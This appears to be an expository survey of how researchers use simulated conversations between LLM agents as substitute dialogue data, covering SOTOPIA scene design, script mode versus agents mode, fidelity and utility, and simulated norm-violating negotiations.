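# Simulated conversations between LLM agents as a substitute for missing dialogue data

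## Why conversations are simulated when none have been recorded

Developers of dialogue systems use the term "simulated conversation" for a dialogue in which large language models write the speakers' lines. A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The developers describe the speakers, their relationship and what each of them wants, and the models generate the dialogue. The developers then use the transcript in place of a record of real people talking, either to train another model or to fill a store of ready answers.

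A system that advises someone during a live conversation might help a student talk to a senior professor in a conference break. Its developers would like thousands of everyday conversations in which each remark by the other person is paired with a good suggested reply. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *SocialMind*, set out to build such a system, found no dataset of that kind, and had two models act out the conversations.

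Large collections of recorded talk exist. *Acoustic and Facial Markers of Perceived Conversational Success in Spontaneous Speech* (2026) analyses one of them, *CANDOR*, which contains more than 1,500 half-hour video calls. But the callers were strangers, so none of them is talking to their own boss. Afterwards they rated how well the conversation went, but the collection includes no advice on individual turns.

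### Why the records are missing

Privacy is the most obvious reason to simulate conversations. People seldom record their everyday talk, and where records exist, as with text messages, law and privacy rightly restrict how researchers may use them, as Kim, Hessel and colleagues (2022) note in *SODA*. Consent solves only part of the problem. For *Seamless Interaction* (2025), a large collection of filmed conversations, moderators told participants several times to avoid identifying or private matters, and the team still had to screen all 14,000 hours of raw footage for personal material. In other fields the obstacle is ownership. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) points out that conversations with an IT help desk often belong to the company that runs the system.

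Medical dialogue data is scarce for several reasons. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) reports that the large public collections of doctor-patient dialogue consist mostly of online consultations in a few languages. They also lack the labels a model would have to learn, such as how urgent a message is or which drug the doctor stopped. The carefully annotated collections contain only tens to a few hundred encounters. For ambulance crews radioing ahead to a hospital, or nurses handing over a shift, the survey finds no real reference collection. Any sample will also contain few cases of a rare disease. Outside medicine, some social situations are similarly rare, and a researcher studying rudeness in negotiations could record a great many of them and get only a handful of useful cases.

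Collecting even a small set of real dialogues takes considerable effort. For *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained 256 pre-consultation dialogues from a hospital's cardiology department, and six trained annotators checked the transcripts against the audio. Two models then used the patient profiles from those dialogues to produce 9,714 new dialogues.

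Every kind of dialogue data is scarcer in languages other than English. The usual remedy is to translate an English dataset, but *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025) criticises this for leaving the content culturally English. *SEADialogues* (2025), a set of LLM-written dialogues in eight Southeast Asian languages, starts from the same criticism, that speakers in translated dialogues still discuss hotels that do not exist in their country.

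### Why paying people to invent dialogues helps only partly

Before models could write passable dialogue, researchers paid workers on online platforms to make it up. *CRWIZ* (2020) notes that a dialogue needs two people at the same time, that one person writing both sides tends to produce unnatural text, and that it is difficult to get anonymous workers to take on a role. *Building a Conversational Agent Overnight with Dialogue Self-Play* (2018) warns that workers, who read from an instruction sheet, may state every requirement in their first message, whereas a real customer might mention the date and only later remember the number of guests. *PLACES* (Chen, Papangelis and colleagues, 2023) points out that some conversations demand a background that the workers do not have.

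*NatCS* (Gung, Moeng and colleagues, 2023) compares the length of artificial and real service dialogues. The average conversation ranged from 14 to 22 turns across four existing artificial datasets, and from 53 to 100 across transcripts from five real call centres. The team then collected its own invented dialogues by giving participants mock company profiles and a list of complications to include, such as small talk, a change of mind or a pause to look something up. These dialogues averaged 60 to 72 turns. Good instructions can therefore bring invented dialogues much closer to real ones in length, though the team concedes that the method is slow and expensive.

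Since then, some crowd workers appear to have started using LLMs to write their answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowd workers, 44 reported receiving LLM-written answers. The true number could be higher or lower, because most of them relied on suspicious style or implausibly quick answers, which can wrongly implicate human writers and miss careful LLM users. A developer who pays for human dialogues today may therefore be buying simulated ones, without knowing which model wrote them or what the worker asked it to do.

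### Agents, personas and role-play

An *LLM agent* is a large language model that speaks or acts turn by turn and has a role, a goal and a memory of the conversation. The developer gives it a *persona*, which is a description of its character's background, interests and traits. *Role-play* is a conversation in which each speaker is a model instructed to act as a described person. A model that plays only the human user of a dialogue system, while the system plays itself, is usually called a *user simulator*.

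The setup can be very simple. In *LLM Roleplay* (2024), by Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, one model receives a persona (age group, gender, race, education, whether a native speaker of English) and a goal, and writes an opening question. A chatbot answers. A short program passes the answer back and tells the first model either to ask a follow-up question or to print an agreed stop word. This repeats until the model prints the stop word or the conversation reaches a fixed number of turns. The persona measurably affects the wording. With one of the models, the ratio of different words to total words rose from 0.28 without any personal details to 0.61 with all of them. This ratio measures how varied the language is, but not whether such people would use it.

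Much of what goes wrong in simulated conversations comes from *post-training*. After a model has learned to continue text (*pretraining*), its makers train it to follow instructions and to prefer the kind of answer that people approve of. This makes the model usable as an assistant, but it tends to keep an assistant's manners when it plays another role. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated users are typically too cooperative and write messages that are too tidy. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and lose patience.

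### From rules to language models

Simulating one side of a conversation is much older than LLMs. *Goal Alignment in LLM-Based User Simulators for Conversational AI* (2025) traces it to statistical models of user behaviour from 1997. Simulators with an agenda followed ten years later. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) describes them as programs that hold a goal, such as a table for four on Friday, and a list of pending actions, from which they pick the next move using hand-written rules. Neural networks later replaced the rules with behaviour learned from data, but *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) observes that this required enough data to learn from. Neural simulators therefore did not help anyone who lacked data.

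LLMs changed this because they have already been trained on a great deal of dialogue. Three projects from 2022 and 2023 mark this change. The models they used are long out of date, but later work still follows their patterns.

For *SODA*, Kim and colleagues began with fragments of social common sense in symbolic form, for instance that a person who moves closer to a goal must already have taken a first step. They had GPT-3.5 expand each fragment into a story of two or three sentences and then write a conversation that fits the story, because the same model produced dull conversations without context. About 1.5 million of the 2.2 million conversations passed the filters. Human judges preferred the results to two well-known human-written datasets on nearly every criterion, including naturalness. The dialogues in those datasets were also artificial, so the comparison shows that a model in 2022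 could outdo people at inventing small talk. It did not test the model against recorded conversations.

*PLACES* needed even less, just ten short conversations that the first author wrote in about 45 minutes. Prompted with three of them at a time, an open model generated 5,592 more. Chen and colleagues then trained one chatbot on the generated conversations and others on two human-written datasets. People who chatted with them rated them about equally, and the only statistically significant difference was that a chatbot trained on human dialogues was rated more interesting.

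In both projects a single model wrote all the lines. *CAMEL*, a 2023 framework that *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (2023) describes and reuses, instead gave two GPT-3.5 agents a role each and had them solve a task by talking to each other. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, call the first approach script mode and the second agents mode, and the choice between them matters a good deal.

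Researchers have not settled on consistent terms. Medical researchers often reserve "simulated" for dialogues that people act out or write, and call those that an LLM generates "synthetic". *Building a Cultural Perspective on Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) sorts its datasets this way. Researchers who study LLM agents call LLM-generated dialogues "simulated" too.

### Two uses for a transcript

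Simulated conversations can serve as *training data* for a model that then writes its own answers or assigns its own labels. Simulation has an advantage over recording here because the developer can choose the label first and have the text written to match. In one of Apartsin and Aperstein's case studies, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages in the voice of new mothers, each from a prompt that specified how serious the complaint was. Apartsin and Aperstein acknowledge that someone still has to check whether the messages fit the intended labels. But a model given only a record and a request for a realistic conversation will return small variations on a single one, according to *Generating Schema-Aligned Synthetic Dialogues and Measuring Their Diversity* (2026), whose pipeline therefore varies the settings for each conversation.

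Conversations used as *cache data* are stored unchanged. A *semantic cache* is a store of past answers that a program looks up by similarity of meaning instead of exact wording, and its *hit rate* is the share of queries it can answer without calling the model. Caching is attractive because it is fast, and a suggestion during a live conversation is useless if it arrives late. Different faults matter in training and caching. One bad dialogue among ten thousand will hardly affect a trained model, but a bias shared by all of them will. In a cache, a single bad answer is returned word for word whenever a query matches it.

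### Fidelity and utility

Asking whether simulated conversations are realistic combines two questions, one about fidelity and one about utility. *Fidelity* is how closely the simulated behaviour matches that of real people, in its distribution as well as its average. *Utility* is how much the simulated data improves the system built from it, measured on real cases.

Dialogues can be quite useful even when they are not fully realistic. Gung and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the turns that move a service call forward, such as a customer stating a request, and tested it on real calls. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The classifier scored 31.6 when trained on an older dataset built from simulator templates and 54.1 when trained on the team's own play-acted and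 invented dialogues. Training on real calls gave 59.6 when the calls came from other domains and 64.2 when they came from the same one. Although expert graders could tell the invented dialogues from real ones, the classifier trained on the team's dialogues produced labels that were right about as often as those of the classifier trained on real calls from other domains, but it missed more cases.

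Realism and usefulness rose together in that experiment, but they may not always do so. In a set of a hundred simulated conversations where an employee asks for a raise, each one might seem real. But if the manager agrees in ninety-five of them, the set misrepresents how often such requests succeed, and an adviser trained on it will make people far too confident. Reading the transcripts one at a time would not reveal this. Simulations can also reach plausible outcomes through unrealistic exchanges. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten sets of counselling dialogues and found that the synthetic ones often end plausibly, but the patient's mood responds less to what the counsellor has just said than it does in real support chats. A model trained on them could learn that people feel better towards the end without learning what helped.

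The usefulness of simulated conversations has to be tested with real people. Suh and colleagues trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users, then compared each copy with the original assistant in a study with 283 participants. The copy trained against a model that was only instructed to role-play a user improved its training scores but won just 51% of comparisons, no better than chance. The copy trained against a simulator that had itself been trained on real users' messages won 58%.

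Many studies never test on real data. Apartsin and Aperstein report that almost all of their thirteen case studies both train and test models on synthetic text, so a score of 0.97 measures how well a model reads more text from the same source. They regard training on synthetic data and testing on real data as the most decisive evidence of utility, and say that such evidence is still accumulating.

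Evidence on simulated conversations needs to show whether a system built from them serves real people better than one built without them, or from the few real records available. It also needs to show whether simulated speakers refuse, take offence, give in and walk away as often as people do, and for the same reasons. If an LLM does the scoring, the evidence needs to show whether it can detect faults that it shares with the LLM that wrote the dialogue. Developers simulate conversations because they lack real ones, which they also need to check the simulation. But a test set can be far smaller than a training set, so they may still be able to collect enough real conversations for testing. *LLM-Rubric*, for example, used simulated users for the training dialogues and real ones for the final test.

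## How a simulated conversation is set up and who knows what in it

Before two LLM agents can talk, a developer has to decide who they are, where they meet, what each wants and how much each knows about the other. The last is easy to get wrong. A real buyer does not know the lowest price the seller would take, and if the simulated buyer does, the transcript will be unlike haggling between people.

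Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built the *SOTOPIA* framework to test models' social skills, and it makes these decisions in a uniform way. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) calls it the most authoritative benchmark in that field. A developer who needs dialogue data has to make the same decisions, and projects such as *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) have since used the framework for training.

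### From social factors to a scene

A *social factor* is a condition that changes what is proper to say, such as the relation between the speakers or the formality of the occasion. SocialMind's developers worked from a list of such factors, and *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses six: whether a human user takes part, how many characters there are, what sort of relationship they have (one of authority, say, or of buying and selling), how their interests relate, which basic need is at stake, and how formal the occasion is. Drawing a random value for each factor gives a template, such as two people of unequal rank who meet formally, have opposed interests and care about their standing. A model then writes a scene from the template and ten random keywords, which make the scenes more varied. People review the scenes that pass an automatic filter.

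For SOTOPIA, GPT-4 wrote 90 scenes. The team put samples from older datasets into the prompts to make the scenes more varied, checked every scene by hand and removed a tenth of them. In one scene, a person is selling an antique chair on his patio for $100 and another person is interested in it. Both agents see this description.

*AgentSense* (Mou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) builds 245 scene templates from film and television scripts. GPT-4o replaced names and other identifying details, because a model that recognises an episode of *Friends* may have memorised how the scene ends. The templates cover more kinds of situation than SOTOPIA's 90 scenes, but screenwriters choose scenes for their drama, so confrontations and confessions are probably more common in them than in ordinary life.

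### Personas, goals and secrets

SOTOPIA has 40 characters. Each has a profile, also written by GPT-4, that gives a name, age, gender, occupation, personality, moral values, decision-making style, public information and a secret. How much of the profile the other agent sees depends on the characters' relationship. Family members, friends and romantic partners see everything except the secret. Acquaintances see the name, occupation, pronouns and public information, and strangers see nothing.

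Each agent also receives a private goal. In the chair scene, the buyer's goal is to pay $80 and the seller's is to get $90, so there is no sale unless one of them gives way. The share of such simulations that end in a deal therefore depends heavily on how far apart the scene's author sets the goals.

The scene description that both agents read can reveal their private goals. *SocialVeil* (2026) adapts scenes from existing benchmarks and first has GPT-4o rewrite each shared description to remove hints about either agent's goal. Mou and colleagues also remove such hints. In the first version of the background for their *Friends* example, one character discovered another's secret at a party. In the final version, he only noticed something unusual about her.

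### Turns, endings and scores

The two agents in SOTOPIA take turns. At each turn the model receives the scene, its character, its goal and everything that has happened so far. It picks one of five moves (speak, gesture, do something physical, do nothing, or leave) and writes out the words or the action. The conversation ends when an agent leaves or after 20 turns, a limit chosen because people could usually finish the tasks in that many. In AgentSense, which allows more than two characters, the agents speak in random order after an opening greeting and stop after 15 turns, the average length of the scenes in the scripts.

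A turn limit is a crude way to end a conversation, because with a limit of 20, a negotiation counts as failed even if the agents would have agreed in turn 21. *Classic AI Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (2026) reports that agents given little more than a prompt often produce fluent dialogue that still fails to simulate the situation. Its system, EpisodeSim, therefore keeps a separate record of what the characters have promised, the state of the objects around them, and what has to happen before the encounter can end.

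GPT-4 reads each finished SOTOPIA conversation and scores each agent on seven scales. The main one is goal completion, from 0 to 10. The others cover believability, knowledge gained, secrets kept, the relationship, social rules and material benefit. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues compared these scores with human ratings of 200 conversations. For characters played by models, the correlation was 0.71 for goal completion but only 0.22 for keeping secrets, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The goal score is therefore usable as an average over many conversations, but the secret score is a poor way to tell whether an agent gave something away.

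### How thinly a set of dialogues covers the possibilities

The number of possible situations is the product of the numbers of values that the factors can take. In *Social Arena* the six factors have 2, 3, 5, 3, 5 and 2 values:

2 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 900 combinations

The benchmark contains 5,702 scenarios, or about six per combination if they are spread evenly. Adding another factor with five values, such as location, would raise the number of combinations to 4,500 and leave fewer than 1.3 scenarios for each.

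Random draws also spread unevenly. If *N* combinations are equally likely, the chance that *n* draws all miss a particular one is (1 − 1/*N*)ⁿ. For 5,702 draws from 4,500 combinations, that chance is 0.28, so about 1,270 combinations would have no scenario. A developer who generated only 450 dialogues would miss about 61% even of the original 900 combinations.

SOTOPIA's 40 characters can form 780 pairs, which makes 70,200 combinations with its 90 scenes. Many of these are impossible because, for example, a family dinner requires characters who are related. The standard run uses only 450 combinations, five pairs for each scene, so its conversations cover only 90 situations. AgentSense's 1,225 scenarios likewise come from 245 templates, with an average of five different casts for each.

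A developer may not need scenarios covering every combination of the six factors in *Social Arena*. Any two factors have at most 25 combinations of values, so 5,702 scenarios supply more than 200 examples of each. A model trained on them could learn how rank and formality jointly affect wording. Pairs are not enough when three conditions interact. A joke may be fine with one's boss at a party or with a friend in hospital, and a boss in hospital may welcome a visit, but joking with a boss in hospital is riskier than these examples suggest. People would want an assistant's advice on such cases, so a developer does better to choose the important combinations deliberately than to rely on random draws.

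### Script, agents and mindreaders

Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) used SOTOPIA's characters and scenes to test how much it matters who knows what. They ran every scene in script mode, where a single writer knows everything about both characters and writes both sides, and in agents mode, where neither agent sees the other's goal. These modes differ both in what the writer knows and in the number of writers, so comparing them can't show which difference is responsible for a result. To separate the two, they added a third mode, *mindreaders*, which is agents mode with both characters' goals and secrets in both prompts.

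Zhou, Su and colleagues tested two models, GPT-3.5 and the open model Mixtral-8x7B, with 450 simulations per model and mode. GPT-4 scored the results.

| Mode | Who writes the lines | Whose goals are in the prompt | Goal score, GPT-3.5 | Goal score, Mixtral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script | One model, all at once | Both characters' | 8.44 | 8.40 |
| Mindreaders | Two agents in turn | Both characters' | 7.45 | 8.30 |
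| Agents | Two agents in turn | The speaker's own | 6.95 | 7.49 |

Script mode therefore makes the models look more socially capable than they are when they have to find things out by talking. The order was the same when the characters had names but no background. Access to the partner's information closes 0.81 of the 0.91 points between agents and scripts for Mixtral, but only 0.50 of 1.49, about a third, for GPT-3.5. Most of GPT-3.5's advantage in script mode therefore comes from something else about writing a script.

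*SPASM* (2026) describes any generation set-up by the model θ, the sampling settings ω (such as the temperature, which controls how randomly words are chosen) and the prompt *c*. A script keeps all three fixed for the whole dialogue. Role-by-role generation may use one pair, (ω_A, *c*_A), for the first speaker and another, (ω_B, *c*_B), for the second. If both pairs are identical, the result is a script again, so role-by-role generation can produce every distribution of dialogues that a single writer can. The modes therefore differ in their prompts rather than in the number of models, both in the information the prompts contain and in the task they set. The mindreaders had all the information, but each prompt still told the model to speak as one character and pursue that character's goal, whereas the script prompt asked for a scene between two people based on the goals of both.

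Agents mode may have separated what the two agents knew less strictly than described. Zhou, Su and colleagues print an example prompt for two strangers at a party that hides the partner's goal but includes his background and his secret, that he comes from an oil family and has rejected its fortune. SOTOPIA's rules would have hidden all of this from a stranger. The example could be a misprint. Either way, the target prices and lists of friends that matter for the next two results are part of each agent's goal, which its partner could not see.

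### Bargaining: 94% against 30%

In one group of scenes, a buyer and a seller haggle over a second-hand item, each with a target price. The script-mode dialogues ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for the agents-mode dialogues. In the transcripts, Zhou, Su and colleagues found that agents tended to leave when a deal looked unlikely, while scripted characters kept going until they reached one.

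The likelier explanation for this is excessive agreement. Leaked knowledge is not enough to explain it, because the mindreaders also knew each other's target price, yet their goal scores in these scenes were significantly lower than the scripts'. A single writer with two goals to satisfy can have both characters accept a price. Two agents with separate instructions have opposed interests, and so a reason to object, even if each knows what the other wants.

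Zhou, Su and colleagues do not report how often people with the same items and target prices reach a deal, so the experiment cannot show that 30% is the realistic rate. GPT-3.5 agents might well give up too early. Still, the two rates are 64 points apart, so at least one of them differs from the human rate by 32 points or more.

### The mutual friend: 0.13 against 0.39

In a second group of scenes, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. In the printed example, Donovan and Benjamin each have a list of five friends with their hobbies and employers, and only Jacob is on both. They are told not to simply list the names. Zhou, Su and colleagues measured how far into the conversation the shared name first appeared, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. The average was 0.13 in script mode and 0.39 in agents mode. In a 20-turn conversation, these averages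 correspond to the third and eighth turns.

In the example script, Donovan exchanges a few pleasantries and then asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob. A random pick from Donovan's list would have had a one in five chance of being right. A real person could guess right once, but not over a whole set of conversations. The model had both lists in its prompt, so the answer leaked into a question that was supposed to discover it.

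The measurement is a little rough, since an agent can also mention the right name early by listing every name, as Benjamin does in the agents-mode example, against his instructions. Here too, there is no human average to compare with either figure. But unlike the bargaining result, this one fits the leaked-knowledge explanation well. In these scenes the mindreaders scored about as high as the scripts, and both did significantly better than the ordinary agents, so access to the answer accounts for nearly all of the difference when the task is to find something out.

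SOTOPIA's standard secret score would not have revealed the leak, which became visible only with a measure designed for the particular task. On the standard score, which goes down to −10, scripts did slightly worse than agents across all scenes with GPT-3.5 (−0.13 against −0.05) and slightly better with Mixtral (−0.10 against −0.20).

### Training an agent on scripts

Scripts look more successful, so a developer may hope that an agent can learn from them. Zhou, Su and colleagues tried this by *fine-tuning* GPT-3.5, which means training the existing model further on a small set of examples. They created 269 new scenes with five pairs of characters each and had GPT-3.5 write the dialogues in script mode, which gave 1,252 usable conversations. Each line became a training example in which the model received the speaker's own goal, the scene and the conversation so far, and had to produce that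 line.

This conversion removes the partner's private information from the input but keeps the line that depended on it. When Donovan asks about Jacob, the example lists Donovan's five friends but gives no reason to pick Jacob. The model can learn from this only to name someone confidently, not how to find a mutual friend. In the printed test conversation, the fine-tuned agent asks about Chris without success, then moves on to Demetrius.

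The overall goal score nevertheless rose from 6.95 to 7.93, still below the scripts' 8.44. Zhou, Su and colleagues compared two groups of scenes and found nearly all of the improvement in bargaining, where the share of deals rose from 30% to 93%, while the mutual-friend scenes barely improved. The fine-tuned agent had picked up the scripts' agreeable style, and it scored well for closing deals whether or not it had negotiated well. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have mistaken this for better social skill. A product that advised real sellers on that basis would lead them to accept poor offers.

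### Why the less informed agents sounded less natural

Agents mode is closer to real life in what each speaker knows, but people found its dialogues less natural. Nine graduate students read pairs of conversations, one from each mode, and clearly preferred the scripts when asked which sounded more like an interaction two people would have.

The agents' main fault was that they talked too much and repeated themselves. In one example, two friends on a road trip each want the other to drive. The agents exchange long, considerate paragraphs about how well they understand each other's tiredness, while in the script one of them yawns. Lack of information does not seem to be the cause, because the mindreaders talked the same way. Their turns averaged 28 words with GPT-3.5 and 32 with Mixtral. After fine-tuning on scripts, the average fell to 15, and the students' preference for scripts was no longer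 quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

On SOTOPIA's 20 hardest tasks, people playing the characters wrote 16.8 words per turn, while GPT-4 wrote 45.5. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues observed that GPT-4 always rephrased what the other person had said before answering, and attributed this to training on human feedback. These habits would show most in agents mode, where the model produces one reply at a time like a chatbot. A model that writes a script imitates a kind of text in which people speak briefly. Instructions to be brief and casual helped GPT-4 in almost every case but did not work reliably for other models.

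The students could see the characters' goals and still preferred dialogues with leaked names and too many deals. A reader who judges one conversation at a time prefers smooth exchanges, but real ones are often not smooth. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) treats inconsistency and failure to cooperate as inherent to human conversation and counts how often they occur. Fine-tuning on scripts thus made the dialogues smoother but worsened the leaks and excess deals, which readers overlook.

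### What newer models change

GPT-3.5 and Mixtral date from 2023, so their exact scores and deal rates may not hold for current models. Later studies have revisited parts of the comparison.

In *Resonant Minds*, Shangguan, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed GPT-4o agents in SOTOPIA's 90 scenes, with 50 new personas and private goals. Before each reply, the agent writes down what its partner probably believes, wants, intends and feels. It then drafts several answers, three GPT-4o evaluators score each draft for empathy, strategy and consistency with the persona, and the draft with the highest average becomes the reply. These agents did better than script mode on several dimensions of dialogue quality, even though they lacked the partner's private information. Agents without that information therefore don't necessarily produce worse dialogue. But these agents used extra steps, so the result does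 not show that a newer model would match script mode without them. The method also takes a lot of computation, since four drafts per turn would mean twelve evaluations. And because it selects for empathy, it may well make the speakers more considerate than real people are.

The November 2026 comparison of counselling dialogues by Gong and colleagues is less encouraging. It includes 1,200 conversations that a model wrote in a single pass and 190 between separate patient and counsellor agents. To measure whether the patient reacts to the counsellor, Gong and colleagues took every three-turn sequence of patient, counsellor, patient and calculated how much the counsellor's strategy reveals about the patient's next level of distress, beyond what the current level reveals. This is the conditional mutual information I(X_t; Y_{t+1} | Y_t), where X is the counsellor's strategy and Y is the patient's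 distress.

A high value could arise even if neither speaker responds to the other, for example if the counsellor always asks questions early and reassures late while the patient always improves towards the end. Gong and colleagues therefore subtracted the value they obtained after shuffling counsellor turns among moments with the same level of distress in the same fifth of the conversation. On this stricter measure, the simulated patients responded only weakly to the counsellor in both modes. Much of the apparent connection came from the speakers following a shared schedule or having the same author. Agents mode prevents each speaker from knowing the other's thoughts, but does not by itself make them respond to what the other says.

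Human judges found a related weakness in newer models. In *Social Arena*, annotators compared replies from 15 models, including GPT-5.1, and explained their preferences. Six of the ten most frequent topics in their comments concerned what the character did, and comments on actions such as calming a conflict or bringing something to a real conclusion were mostly negative. Comments on staying in character were more evenly split between praise and criticism. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models interpret social situations better than they act on them.

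Script mode is still in use. Qwen-3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B wrote complete two-speaker transcripts of customer-service conversations to train *PersonaPlex* (2026), a speech model that can take on different roles. Writing a dialogue in one pass takes a single model call, while agents might need 20, which matters to a developer who wants many thousands of dialogues. Script mode is also fairly safe when neither speaker has anything to hide, as when a caller asks about opening hours, but it becomes risky when the outcome depends on something one side does not know, such as how much the company is prepared to refund.

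### The simulation card

Readers can allow for these faults only if they know how the dialogues were generated, and published studies often omit this. Zhou, Su and colleagues had to read the code of *Generative Agents*, a well-known 2023 simulation of a small town, to find out which mode it had used for its conversations. They found that the first version used something close to script mode.

They propose that every study publish a *simulation card*, a short form modelled on the "model cards" that describe trained models. It first records whether one model or several wrote the dialogue, what information the agents did not share, how the agents work, whether people took part, and which platform and subject area the simulation used. It then states the intended use, such as training or evaluation, and the measures that suit that use, with separate entries for how closely the dialogue resembles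 human interaction, how well the agents achieve their goals and how well they follow social norms. The card ends with ethical considerations and caveats.

A card of this kind would have revealed the leak in the mutual-friend dialogues, because its entry for shared information would read "everything". It might not have revealed the excess of deals, because it has no separate field for the rule that ends a conversation or for how often each outcome occurred. Anyone who reuses a set of simulated negotiations needs to know both.

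## Conversations that keep or break social norms

A *social norm* is a group's informal rule about acceptable behaviour. An assistant that warns people before they offend someone has to recognise when a remark breaks such a rule, so its developers need many examples of violations. Wu and Goldwasser (2024) note in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that experts at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies language data to researchers, searched online videos by hand and found only a limited number. Developers can have language models write the violations instead, although post-training has taught those models to be polite.

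### A seller who is rude at random

Hua, Qu and Haffari (2024), in *Assistive Large Language Model Agents for Socially-Aware Negotiation Dialogues*, wanted to test an assistant that rewrites offensive remarks in a business negotiation before the other side receives them. They call this rewriting *remediation*. Two GPT-3.5 agents negotiate over an industrial product, a house or a salary. Only one of the two ever breaks norms, namely the seller or, in the salary talks, the job seeker. For a sale, the program runs through these steps:

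1. It tosses a weighted coin that comes up heads with probability 0.4.
2. On heads, the seller agent receives five examples of norm violations and writes a remark of that kind. On tails, it writes an ordinary reply.
3. With remediation on, a third agent rewrites the offensive remark, and only the new version enters the conversation.
4. A moderator agent checks whether the negotiation is over.
5. If it is not, the buyer agent replies, the moderator checks again, and the program returns to the coin.

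The five examples cover disrespect for the buyer's goals, concern only for one's own interests, insulting or discriminatory language, disregard for the buyer's culture, and dishonesty. The prompt calls for intense or extreme language and has the seller tag each violation, so nobody has to label the dialogues afterwards.

The tosses are independent, so the chance that a conversation with *n* seller turns contains no violation is 0.6ⁿ, or about 8% for five turns. This ensures plenty of rude dialogues, but the tosses don't depend on what the buyer has just said. Hua and colleagues describe the violations as slips that happen during a deadlock or a heated exchange. In the program, the seller is as likely to insult the buyer right after a generous offer as during a deadlock, so a model trained on these dialogues can learn what rudeness looks like but not what provokes it.

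The dialogues are in Chinese because Hua and colleagues thought GPT-3.5 was unlikely to write norm violations in English, where they would conflict with OpenAI's policies. The model's safety training evidently had less effect in Chinese. A developer who wanted the same negotiations in English would have had to translate them, which introduces a cultural mismatch.

### What rudeness did to the deals

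Hua and colleagues ran 100 test negotiations per topic and counted how many ended in a deal.

| Condition | Product | House | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violations | 90% | 78% | 90% |
| Violations left as they were | 74% | 60% | 80% |
| Violations rewritten, instructions only | 76% | 66% | 84% |
| Violations rewritten, with selected examples | 82% | 76% | 90% |

Norm violations lowered the deal rate by 16, 18 and 10 percentage points in the three topics. The best rewriting agent recovered 8, 16 and 10 of those points. Across all three topics, it raised the number of deals from 214 to 248 out of 300, a difference too large to put down to chance.

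This agent had eight earlier rewrites in its prompt as examples. To choose them, Hua and colleagues let simulated negotiations continue from a rewrite made with a candidate example and from one made without it, then compared the outcomes by a score:

R = 0.7 × price + 0.1 × deal + 0.1 × trust + 0.1 × business relationship

Price runs from 0 to 1, and deal is 1 or −1. Trust and business relationship are 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether a GPT-3.5 evaluator rates them as improved, unchanged or worse. Moving from the lowest price to the highest adds 0.7 to the score, while turning lost trust into gained trust adds only 0.2. The selection therefore favours rewrites that earn the rude party more money, which may not be the most considerate ones. The selection also made little difference to the deal rate. An agent that looked up the eight most similar earlier cases reached 80%, 76% and 86%, which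 is six fewer deals in 300 than with the selection and could easily be chance.

GPT-3.5 played the buyer as well, so the fall from 90% to 74% shows how GPT-3.5 continues a negotiation after a rude remark. A human buyer might walk out more often, or might put up with the rudeness because they need the product. Hua and colleagues point out that the result agrees with social-science theory on broken expectations. But GPT-3.5 learned from text in which people say that rudeness ruins deals, so it could repeat that claim whether or not it is true.

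The prompts also steer conversations with norm violations towards failed deals. The seller's prompt states that mutual trust makes a deal easier, and the buyer also has goals concerning the relationship. Two of the five example violations include the explanation that such behaviour makes the transaction fail. The seller's prompt for ordinary turns also includes an instruction to advance the negotiation, which is missing from the prompt for rude turns. Some deals may therefore have been lost because of turns that made no progress.

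The trust scores are hard to believe. GPT-4 judged that trust had increased in 78% of the finished product negotiations without norm violations and still in 66% of those with violations that were not rewritten. A seller who is offensive in two turns out of five should not gain trust in two thirds of negotiations. Either the simulated buyers' responses were far too lenient or GPT-4 rated trust too high.

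Three doctoral students also read a sample of 120 dialogues. They thought that about 80% of the best agent's rewrites helped towards a deal, but that the question of trust did not apply to 51% of the rewrites. These ratings show that the rewrites look helpful to a reader, which is weaker evidence than a real buyer continuing to negotiate. Hua and colleagues mention a small trial in which their own team members preferred the rewritten sentences, but policy restrictions kept them from publishing it.

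### Too harsh in prediction, too forgiving in character

Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, asked 871 people how onlookers would react to 450 everyday norm violations, such as wearing a friend's underwear. Participants expected onlookers to do nothing in 22% of cases when the onlookers were close to the offender, 38% when they were colleagues or acquaintances, and 60% when they were strangers. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the same questions and predicted more punishment than people did. The open models overestimated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66%. The proprietary models did better on strangers, more often predicting that they would do nothing.

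These were onlookers rather than victims, and the participants only predicted what people would do. Still, a model that acted on such predictions when playing the buyer would break off too many negotiations.

Evidence from role-play suggests the opposite. Wu and Goldwasser describe a ChatGPT dialogue about someone who uses a phone in a library, refuses to apologise and makes another visitor angry. When the person finally apologises, the visitor accepts immediately. So models can write milder reactions when they play people than they predict when a researcher asks what those people would do. Hua and colleagues' deal rates could be too high or too low, and only tests with human buyers could show which.

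### RENOVI: 512 dialogues by people, 8,746 by ChatGPT

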